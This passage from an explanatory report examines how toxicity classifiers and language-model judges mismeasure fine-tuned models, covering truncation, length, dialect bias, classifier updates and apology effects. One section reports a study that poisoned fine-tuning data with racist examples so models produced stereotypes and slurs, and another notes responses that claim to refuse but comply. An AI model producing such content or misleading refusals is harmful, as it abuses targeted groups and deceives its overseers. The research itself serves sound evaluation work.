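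Prabhumoye and colleagues concluded that averaging chunks is unreliable, but they did not consider that the 501-character limit may explain their results. If a document's score reflects only its opening, splitting the document adds the openings of later chunks to the average. For the 9,917-character document, the second half would have to begin with a passage that scored about 0.40, which is plausible. The published numbers are consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it.

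If the limit did apply, it also affected the main experiment. The researchers scored their training data in samples of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 characters, so each score would have reflected about a twentieth of its sample.

### Words and sentences cut at a token limit

Many evaluations avoid long texts by stopping the model after a fixed number of tokens, which can cut the last word short. For example, an answer about "assonance" in poetry might end in "ass", which a classifier that builds words from characters could wrongly classify as vulgar.

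The limit can also cut off the part of a sentence that changes its meaning. If "Some people claim that immigrants are all criminals, but the figures show otherwise" is cut after "criminals", the remaining text repeats a slur on a whole group without the rebuttal.

Scoring errors caused by cutting answers off at a token limit affect the two models unequally if fine-tuning changes how many answers reach the limit. With a limit of 50 tokens, a model that usually finishes in 30 loses almost nothing, while one that usually writes 200 loses the end of nearly every answer. To check, an evaluator can trim each output back to its last complete sentence and score it again. If the gap between the models' scores shrinks, the cutoff probably caused some of the original gap.

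### When one flagged sentence is enough

An evaluator who wants to avoid both dilution and truncation might score each sentence separately and count an answer as toxic if any sentence is flagged. Longer answers then become more likely to be flagged by mistake. If the classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless answer of n sentences is

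1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When f is 0.5%, the classifier flags 2.0% of harmless answers with 4 sentences, 4.9% of those with 10 and 9.5% of those with 20. A tuned model that writes 20 sentences where its reference model wrote 4 would therefore be flagged 7.5 percentage points more often, even if neither model wrote anything toxic. The classifier's specificity is 99.5% on single sentences from either model, but on whole answers it falls from 98.0% to 90.5%.

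In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. If a classifier wrongly flags a particular word, an answer that uses the word in ten sentences may trigger ten false alarms but counts as only one flagged answer. This clustering makes the share of flagged answers grow more slowly than the formula predicts.

Real toxicity accumulates with length in the same way. A model that writes one toxic sentence in every thousand will produce one in 0.4% of its 4-sentence answers and in 2.0% of its 20-sentence answers. That rise is a real change in how often users receive an answer containing abuse. Reporting the toxic share per sentence as well as per answer distinguishes a model that has become more abusive from one that only writes more. Both figures still include false alarms, which only human labels can identify.

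### The highest score out of 25

Something similar happens when an evaluator takes several answers to each prompt. To build RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and split each sentence in half. The first half became the prompt. They then had each model write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt and calculated two figures that later studies widely adopted:

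- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher.

On prompts that Perspective had scored as non-toxic, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%. Both are close to worst-case measures, so they are a poor guide to a typical output. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 48% would mean that only 2.6% of individual continuations scored as toxic. Since some prompts are riskier than others, the true average must be higher, but it could still be far below 48%.

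Taking more samples raises both expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, even when the model hasn't changed. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100. More samples also give the classifier more chances to flag harmless text by mistake. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless continuations, a model that never writes anything toxic still has a toxicity probability of 11.8% over 25 samples. If a change of style doubles that error rate to 1%, the toxicity probability rises to 22.2%.

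Expected maximum toxicity also depends on how varied a model's outputs are. A model that gives nearly the same answer 25 times has few chances to produce an unusually high score. Fine-tuning that makes a model more repetitive can therefore lower its expected maximum toxicity even if its average toxicity stays the same.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports a related problem in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares many language models. HELM takes five continuations per prompt, with settings that can make some models write the same text five times. It counts identical toxic texts once but still divides by five. A model that repeats one toxic continuation five times therefore scores 20% toxic on that prompt, while a model that writes five different toxic continuations scores 100%.

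HELM also uses Perspective's score for the first section that the API identifies in a text, whereas the original RealToxicityPrompts method uses the score for the whole text. Their results are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time to correct errors and keep up with changing language. Users could not select an older version, and Jigsaw warned them that it could not announce every update. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores dated from before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the researchers report it as 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

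Many of the new scores were clearly better. The older version gave 0.87 to a sentence opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and the newer version gave it 0.01. The score for an opening about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for several prompts with swearwords inside longer words rose from below 0.25 to above 0.6. But these improvements don't fix a comparison in which one model was scored with the older version and the other with the newer one.

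Classifier updates can change a benchmark's results within months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored HELM's 37 models in April 2023, the benchmark was about six months old. The toxic share changed for 13 models, which changed the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The smallest of the five clear rises in the Dolly experiment, which used a different classifier, was 2.5 points. Researchers who mixed Perspective versions in one study could easily mistake a 1.7-point change like text-curie-001's for an effect of fine-tuning.

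The shift was larger for UDDIA, a method for making model output less toxic. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% in the published paper to 23.6% when the same texts were rescored a few months after publication. No single correction factor can correct the older scores, because they did not all fall in proportion. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA looked more toxic after rescoring, while a version of GPT-2 further trained on non-toxic text looked less toxic.

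Gehman and colleagues used Perspective scores to choose the training text for that version of GPT-2, then used Perspective to grade the result. Hartmann and colleagues call this kind of evaluation circular. Filtering removes toxic texts and also harmless ones that the classifier wrongly flags, so the tuned model may learn to avoid both. If it does, its score improves partly because it triggers fewer false alarms, and scores from the same classifier can't separate that effect from a real drop in toxicity.

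Scoring two sets of outputs with different classifier versions introduces differential error. Scoring both sets again at the same time corrects this, preferably in mixed order so that an update halfway through affects both equally. If nobody kept the reference model's outputs, the evaluator has to generate new ones.

Pozzobon and colleagues also recommend publishing the outputs with their scores and the scoring date. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest that maintainers rescore a fixed set of control texts with each addition. If the control scores change, all the earlier models need rescoring.

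If results are split into toxic and non-toxic prompts, the prompts need new scores as well as the continuations. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored only the continuations, models looked less toxic than when they rescored both. Under the old labels, the toxic group still included thousands of prompts that the newer version of the classifier scored as non-toxic, and such prompts tend to produce less toxic continuations.

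### After Perspective closes

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. After that, nobody can score a new tuned model with Perspective, so the model's scores will not be comparable with published Perspective scores for the reference model. A project already under way needs to score both models before that date or use a different classifier for both.

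Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. The archive contains all six scores for each text and the time of each request. The request time is the closest available substitute for a version number. The archive does not include the texts, so users must get them from the original datasets, where some may no longer be available.

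Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but not to get Perspective scores for text that models write in future. A formula that converts the new classifier's scores into Perspective scores might also fail on model answers, because their length and style make Perspective's own scores doubtful.

Hartmann and colleagues find fault with each of the obvious replacements:

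- Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, learned from datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its own documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.
- OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and has 13 fixed categories. Users request it under a general name, and OpenAI can replace the model behind that name, so the problem of silent updates remains.
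- With open guard models such as Llama Guard, two studies that use different policies are measuring different things, and researchers often fail to record the exact wording they used.

Hartmann and colleagues advise replacing Perspective with human labels where possible, or else with an open classifier that has a stated version and whose scores have been checked for calibration. An evaluator who downloads an open model can keep the same file for the whole project, which removes the risk of unannounced retraining but not the effects of length. Hartmann and colleagues did not test the replacements, so their paper doesn't show which one handles long answers best. The padding test that revealed Perspective's limit works on any of them.

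## Do dialect and mentions of social groups raise toxicity scores?

Many toxicity classifiers give harmless text a higher score when it contains features of a minority dialect or names a minority group. Researchers have studied the dialect effect most closely for African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary that many African Americans use. A tuned model that uses minority dialects or mentions minority groups more often than its reference model can therefore get higher toxicity scores without being more hostile.

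### How harmless words become signals of toxicity

A classifier learns which words and spellings tend to appear in comments that people have labelled toxic. If a group's name appears mostly in insults, the name itself becomes a signal of toxicity. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this pattern in the Wikipedia discussion comments that Jigsaw used to train an early classifier. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a held-out sample of the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that rate also held for the training comments, Bayes' rule gives

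toxic share of comments containing "gay" = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

The classifier gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Some other group names were much weaker signals of toxicity. The same calculation gives about 12% for "white", 11% for "black" and 9% for "atheist", all close to the average across all comments.

To measure the bias, the researchers inserted many identity terms into toxic and non-toxic sentence templates, such as "I hate all ..." and "... people are just like everyone else". They compared the false-positive rate for each term with the overall rate. They then retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. The total difference between the terms' false-positive rates and the overall rate fell by 29%, while adding the same number of random passages did not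 reduce it. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The imbalance in the training data therefore caused part of the bias, but most of the variation between terms remained.

### African American English in hate-speech data

Dialect can become a signal in the same way. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two sets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They used a statistical model built from tweets and census data to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English (AAE). That estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller set (0.42) and with the label "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

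The researchers then trained a classifier on each set and checked its errors on held-out tweets. The classifier trained on the larger set wrongly labeled 26.0% of non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of non-abusive tweets in white-aligned English (language more typical of white users). The classifier trained on the smaller set had a wider gap for the label "offensive", 46.3% against 9.0%, but some of those tweets carried the label "hate speech" and so were not harmless.

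Of the tweets that crowdworkers had labeled offensive or hateful, the classifier trained on the smaller set also classified 7.9% of the white-aligned ones as harmless, but only 1.1% of the AAE ones. All these rates treat the crowdworkers' labels as correct. Sap and colleagues found that people called fewer AAE tweets offensive when told the likely dialect, so the real false-positive rate for AAE may be higher still.

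Perspective API had a similar problem at the time. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English understand both as harmless.

### Dialect or a few words?

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used more training data and a simpler kind of classifier. They trained one classifier on each of five labelled sets of tweets, including versions of the two that Sap and colleagues used. They ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in black-aligned language and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote in white-aligned language.

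The table shows results for three of the sets. The last column shows the same comparison for only the tweets that contain the form of the n-word ending in "-a", which many African Americans use without hostility.

| Training set and label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio, all tweets | Ratio, tweets with the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 |
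| 25,000 tweets, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 20,000 tweets, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 92,000 tweets, hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 92,000 tweets, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The ratios in the last column are closer to 1 partly because the classifiers react to the word regardless of who uses it. The hate-speech classifier trained on 92,000 tweets flagged over 90% of the tweets containing it in each group. The word appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Multiplying these shares by the flagging rates suggests that tweets containing the word account for roughly 40% of the gap in hate-speech labels between the groups, for both classifiers in the table that use that label.

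Other vocabulary, grammar and spelling could account for the rest, but so could real differences in content. Davidson and colleagues could not rule out differences in content because they had no human toxicity labels for the tweets they compared. The held-out tests by Sap and colleagues are better evidence of scoring errors because they compare the classifier with human labels.

### How much bias remains in later classifiers?

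*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested newer classifiers, including Perspective and two versions of Detoxify. One version, Detoxify Unbiased, is meant to reduce this kind of bias. The table gives the classifiers' scores for two pairs of short sentences.

| Sentence | Perspective | Detoxify | Detoxify Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
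| "I can't forget you" | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "Cant fuhgit you" | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| "You're white" | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| "You're black" | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Changing only the spelling of the first sentence raises its score above a 0.5 threshold on both versions of Detoxify. The unbiased version scores both statements about race lower than the standard version does, but the gap between the two statements is wider, at 0.64 instead of 0.10. The researchers chose these sentences as illustrations, so the examples show that the problem can occur but not how often.

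In a broader test, Resende and colleagues counted expressions from a dictionary of African American speech in tweets, YouTube film reviews and recorded interviews. Among tweets with none of the expressions, the top fifth had Perspective scores of 0.25 or higher, compared with about 0.55 or higher among tweets with at least one. The differences were smaller in the film reviews and interviews. Excluding utterances with swearwords did not significantly change the results, so swearing alone does not explain the pattern.

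However, the dictionary count is a poor measure of dialect. In the interviews, African American speakers and white speakers from Ohio both used about one of the dictionary's expressions per sentence. Many of the expressions must therefore be common in casual English, and part of the effect may come from informality. Evaluators could see a similar effect after fine-tuning on any casual chat.

### Reward models and African American English

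Dialect can also affect the scores used in training. Some forms of preference training use a reward model, which scores a language model's answers in place of human raters. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They rewrote every prompt and answer using rules based on AAE grammar and pronunciation, then checked how often each reward model still scored the better answer higher.

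All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten texts, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the loss was statistically significant for 12 of them. When one prompt was rewritten in dialect as "What my partner iPhone PIN?", a reward model preferred an answer that disclosed a PIN, although it had preferred a refusal when the question was in standard English.

Mire and colleagues compared reward models' scores for the same answers in both versions, because lower accuracy alone does not show that a model scores one dialect higher. Every reward model scored the standard English versions higher on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 (by convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large).

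The result was different for 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated. Six reward models scored the standard English versions higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. Those texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they differ from what reward models normally score. AAE speakers rated the rewritten texts produced by the pronunciation rules as only moderately natural, so the reward models may have given lower scores to odd-looking text as well as to dialect.

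All 17 reward models gave higher scores to answers in standard English, even when the prompt was in African American English (AAE). Preference training with such a reward model could make a language model use less dialect. A toxicity classifier would then flag fewer harmless outputs as toxic, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the training had made the model less hostile.

### Language-model judges and guard models

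The evidence on judges is less clear. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) used three small open models to grade the toxicity of the same statements in 60 varieties of ten language groups. They used rules to turn standard English statements into ten dialects. On average, a judge's accuracy on a dialect differed from its accuracy on standard English by 2.2 to 3.9 points, depending on the judge.

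These figures do not show whether the judges were harsher on dialect, because the measure ignores the direction of the difference. It can also miss a large bias, since a judge that scored standard English too low and dialect too high could be equally accurate on both. The instructions also told the judges that the statements were in various dialects and asked them to rate the effect of dialect on their judgement. An ordinary toxicity prompt doesn't mention dialect, so the bias could be larger in everyday use. Across all languages, the judges matched human labels only about half the time.

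The evidence on guard models is indirect. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems, including two current multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at separating harmful texts from harmless ones that looked similar. This suggests that newer systems still rely too much on surface wording, but a comparison between languages does not measure how much AAE would change a guard model's score.

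Sabadin and colleagues also describe earlier results from HateCheck, a collection of test cases in which the same word appears in hateful and harmless sentences. Four older hate-speech systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. The same systems classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. Fine-tuning that adds in-group terms may therefore cause more false alarms than fine-tuning that adds ordinary profanity. Harmless swearing is also somewhat less likely to explain the higher scores in the Dolly experiment, though Hawkins and colleagues used a different hate-speech classifier.

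### What fine-tuning can change

The calculation in the earlier slang example also works with measured error rates in place of the invented ones. With Sap and colleagues' rates of 26.0% and 4.5%, raising the share of AAE among harmless outputs by 12 percentage points would add 2.6 points to the false-positive rate (0.12 × 21.5). That is about as large as the smallest of the five clear rises in the Dolly experiment. Because the rates come from tweets and an older classifier, this is only a possible size for the effect.

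Formal training data can lower scores in the same way. A model tuned on business letters might stop using slurs but write that people of a certain background are "regrettably unsuited to positions of trust". That sentence is still hostile towards the group, but it contains none of the words that classifiers associate most strongly with abuse. The score may fall because the classifier misses more of the model's hostile outputs. If the evaluator counts rudeness as toxicity, part of that fall is a real improvement.

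Fine-tuning can change how often a model mentions social groups even when it doesn't change the model's dialect. A reference model might refuse a question about prejudice against gay people without naming them. A tuned model that answers helpfully will probably use the word "gay" several times, giving the classifier more chances to wrongly score the answer as toxic. The 400 prompts about race, age, gender and religion in the Dolly experiment are the kind most likely to cause this difference.

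### Dialect in the prompt and in the answer

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, compared a tuned model's answers to prompts in African American English (AAE) with its answers to the same prompts in standard English. Unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, they deliberately made the training data toxic. They mixed the Dolly dataset with up to 200 AAE prompts whose answers repeated racist stereotypes, then tuned small models on the mixture with LoRA.

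With no toxic examples in its training data, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model received Detoxify scores of 5.30 on African American English (AAE) prompts and 0.80 on standard English prompts. With 200 toxic examples and about 4,000 ordinary ones, the scores were 35.07 and 4.47. But the scores did not rise steadily with the share of toxic examples. With 200 toxic examples and 15,000 ordinary ones, the same model scored only 2.43 on AAE prompts, while a 1-billion-parameter version scored 66.1.

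The experiment varied the dialect of the prompts, but the paper does not report the dialect of the answers. A model may reply to AAE in AAE, which could raise its Detoxify score even if the reply is harmless. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B adapts its style to AAE prompts, and that a version without safeguards does so more strongly, with almost no change in accuracy. Fine-tuning that weakens a model's safeguards might therefore also make it use more dialect in its answers.

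Dialect being mistaken for toxicity is unlikely to explain all of the rise that Abbas and colleagues measured. When they asked for racist content, the tuned models produced racial slurs absent from the added training examples, while the original Llama models had refused. When the output is less extreme, an evaluator could estimate the dialect of each answer and compare only the answers in standard English. If answers to AAE prompts still score higher, dialect in the answers cannot be the reason.

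Abbas and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check for ten stereotypes in the models' answers to AAE prompts. GPT-4o found stereotypes in 72% of answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with 200 toxic examples and about 4,000 ordinary ones. It also found them in 34% of answers from a small Qwen model trained with only four toxic examples, although that model's Detoxify score had not risen. The researchers conclude that Detoxify misses stereotypes expressed in polite language.

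That is plausible, but GPT-4o may also have found stereotypes that were not there. It was given a list of the ten stereotypes and the user's AAE prompt, and was asked how biased the answer was towards Black people. The Qwen results include no GPT-4o figure for the untouched model or for standard English prompts, so it is unclear how much of the 34% came from the toxic training. Qwen also sometimes answered in Chinese, which lowered its Detoxify scores.

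### When the difference is real stereotyping

A higher toxicity score on answers to AAE prompts can also reflect worse treatment of AAE speakers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises earlier research in which language models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named their race, but judged them more negatively when only their dialect implied it. The gap was especially large for models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Fine-tuning could widen this gap. For example, a tuned model might encourage a user who asks for career advice in standard English but tell a user who asks the same question in AAE to aim lower. An evaluator who attributed every dialect-linked difference to scoring errors would miss that change.

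Some corrections, such as a higher threshold for AAE text, would hide it too. Sabadin and colleagues point out that making a moderation system less sensitive to a dialect also leaves its speakers less protected. They also found that when researchers report only false positives, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated, because a system that recognises little harm in a language will also flag little harmless text. Checking a correction for dialect therefore requires human-labelled examples of both harmless and hostile text in that dialect.

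## Do length, apology and layout change a language-model judge's verdict?

Length, apologies and layout can all change a language-model judge's verdict, but the direction and size of the change depend on the judge, its prompt and the property it grades. The same change in a tuned model's style may therefore raise its score with one judge and lower it with another. Evaluators can tell a judge to ignore style, which they cannot do with a toxicity classifier, but the instruction does not always work.

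### Early judges favoured longer answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded lists by repeating some of the items, then asked language-model judges to compare each padded list with the original. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude rated the padded list higher more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time.

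Saito and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 also favoured length in ordinary answers by having it compare answers that a small model had written to three creative-writing prompts. It generally chose the longer one. They note that this alone does not show bias, because the longer answers may have been better. They then compared the language-model judges with people, using a public dataset of conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful of two responses. Both tended to choose the longer response, but the language-model judges did so more often.

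The study measures bias as the gap between how often the judge agrees with people when they chose the longer response and how often it agrees when they chose the shorter one. The gap was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

With a gap of 0.328, a tuned model that always writes the longer answer would have a win rate of 66%, even if people chose its answer only half the time. The calculation is the same as in the earlier example of a judge that favours length.

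*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length could also substantially change a model's win rate on a public leaderboard. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The baseline was also GPT-4 Turbo, so its win rate against itself was 50% by definition. That rate fell to 22.9% when the researchers asked the model to be as concise as possible, and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Some of that difference may be fair, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. Dubois and colleagues proposed a statistical correction for length, the length-controlled win rate.

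### Two audits of the same judges

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether length still affects judges' verdicts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges from nine providers using MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with 2,391 expert comparisons of models' answers. The correlation between the difference in the answers' length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, and the researchers concluded that sensitivity to length had fallen substantially since 2023.

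Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each question and an expanded version that was meant to elaborate without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Since the content should be the same, the correct verdict is a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one.

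All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21, so the table shows both measures for the same models. The last three columns give Soumik's bias score with a plain prompt, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt that combined reasoning with a scoring rubric and was run in both orders.

| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Plain prompt (Soumik) | Reasoning (Soumik) | Reasoning, rubric and both orders (Soumik) |
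|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The two measures rank the judges differently. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have the highest correlations of the five judges but the lowest bias scores with the plain prompt. The differences in correlation are probably due to chance, which typically moves a correlation by about 0.02 with 2,391 comparisons.

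Both findings can be true because they come from different kinds of answer pairs. Two answers in MT-Bench usually differ in accuracy, completeness and other ways that can decide the verdict, while Soumik's padded pairs differ in little except length. A judge that uses length only to break ties would show a strong length preference on Soumik's pairs and a weak one on MT-Bench.

That explanation is probably incomplete. In a sample of 400 MT-Bench comparisons that Soumik also used, people called 24% of the pairs ties. If Llama 3.3 favoured longer answers by 0.44 on those pairs and length made no difference on the rest, its net preference over the whole sample would be about 0.11. The correlation might be somewhat lower because it depends on exact lengths, but the published figure is a hundred times lower. Either longer answers were slightly worse on the remaining pairs, which would hide the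 preference, or a preference measured on padded text does not carry over to answers with different content.

A correlation near zero also doesn't show that a judge ignores length. If longer answers were generally better, an accurate judge would have a positive correlation, and a judge with a correlation of zero would be undervaluing longer answers. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from one prompt and one way of measuring length. They also switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, which could matter because, in Soumik's results, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step turned a negligible length preference into a clear preference for longer answers.

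In 16 of Soumik's 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so those pairs did not test padding as intended. Soumik handled this by checking which answer was actually longer. Claude's −0.12 is a margin of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance unless nearly all its other verdicts were ties. The preferences of Llama and Gemini Pro are too large to easily be chance.

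In a second test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version really was more complete. With the plain prompt, every judge chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, which shows that the judges were not simply counting words.

The padded pairs may be the better guide for an evaluator comparing a tuned model with its reference model. Light fine-tuning can leave the substance of many answers almost unchanged, which produces many near-ties. A judge's preference that would hardly affect a comparison of two unrelated models can then decide the result.

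### Comparing judges with people

People also have length preferences, so a judge that shares them adds no error relative to human verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compared judges' preferences with those of human annotators. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured them 9.9 points more. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about 2 points less than people did.

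The comparison supports the idea that length acts partly as a tie-breaker. When annotators called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. This share ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, so a judge tested only in English may behave differently in another language. Llama 3.3 had one of the lowest correlations in the audit by Norman and colleagues but one of the strongest preferences for longer responses here, which is another reason not to treat its low correlation as proof of neutrality.

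Longer answers also tend to score better in specialist tasks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 higher. The comparison held the question and judge constant and accounted for which model wrote each answer. On a second dataset, made up of conversations, the improvement was 1.66 to 3.00 places. These are associations, and a longer medical answer may deserve a better rank because it covers more of what a patient needs to know.

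Attempts to remove a scorer's preference for long answers can leave it biased against them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers during preference training, on concise and wordy correct solutions to school mathematics problems. An older reward model favoured the wordy solutions, while some of the newest ones penalised them. An evaluator who assumes that every scorer rewards length may therefore adjust a tuned model's score in the wrong direction.

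### Apologies in safety judging

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) is the most thorough test of these effects in safety judging. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, self-harm, toxicity and sexually explicit content. The researchers paired responses from a range of models, and three people labelled the safer response in each of the 2,303 pairs. Eleven judges from five model families then compared the same responses.

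The researchers made five changes that should not affect safety, which they call artifacts:

- Apology puts a short apology and a statement of refusal before the response, which otherwise stays the same.
- Authority adds a fake source.
- Halo adds a closing offer of further help.
- Verbosity rephrases the response at greater length with the same meaning.
- Position swaps the order in which the judge receives the two responses.

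One of the two tests, tie detection, has the judge compare a response with an altered copy of itself, so the right verdict is a tie. The score is the altered copy's win rate minus the original's, from −100 to +100. A judge that always declares a tie scores zero, but so does one that never declares a tie and chooses each version equally often.

The other test, called winrate shift, is closer to an ordinary evaluation. The judge compares responses from two different models, and the researchers record how often each model wins. They then alter every response from one model and measure how much its win rate changes. They repeat this with the other model and average the results. For every change except position, they also show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results.

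Each cell in the table gives the tie-detection score, then the winrate shift. A positive shift means the judge favoured the altered response or, in the position column, the response in first place.

| Judge | Apology | Authority | Halo | Verbosity | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66 / 6 | −19 / 0 | 5 / 1 | 8 / 0 | 9 / 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 / 12 | 2 / −1 | −1 / −1 | 1 / 0 | 64 / 4 |
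| Command R Plus | −2 / 1 | −2 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 13 |
| Command R | −49 / −8 | −48 / −8 | −4 / 0 | 8 / −1 | −36 / 0 |
| Mistral Large | 39 / 1 | −3 / −5 | 0 / 0 | −5 / −1 | 0 / −12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 / 5 | −9 / −5 | 2 / 2 | −22 / −2 | 1 / −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 / 4 | −4 / 0 | −17 / −1 | −5 / 0 | −1 / −16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 / 10 | −16 / −5 | 10 / 1 | −12 / −1 | −11 / −29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 / 15 | −10 / −3 | −14 / 0 | −25 / −1 | 5 / −4 |
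| GPT-4o | 83 / 13 | −4 / −7 | 0 / 0 | −14 / −1 | 0 / −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 / 12 | −7 / −5 | 2 / 0 | −9 / −1 | 1 / −23 |

An apology had by far the largest effect on near-identical texts. GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the copy with the apology as safer, with a score of 97 in the paper's table and up to 98 in its text. This preference changed a model's win rate by only 15 points, because most pairs of real responses also differ in content. The judge's preference about length was likewise overwhelming between near-copies but much weaker between different answers.

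Adding an apology to every response causes a 15-point shift, which is still larger than many real differences between models. If fine-tuning added apologies to a fifth of responses, the expected shift would be about 3 points, assuming those responses were typical.

The experiment only added apologies, so it doesn't show what happens when fine-tuning removes them. Removing them may well make judges rate answers as less safe. If so, a model that declines harmful requests as often as its reference model but without apologising, like the Dolly-tuned model that scolded its user, could lose comparisons against that reference model. This wouldn't hold for every judge, since Command R rated apologetic copies as less safe and apologies barely changed Command R Plus's verdicts.

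The added text also includes a refusal, so the test does not isolate the effect of politeness. A response that claims to refuse and then complies is misleading but no safer, so a judge that rates it as safer is still making an error.

### Why extra length did not help

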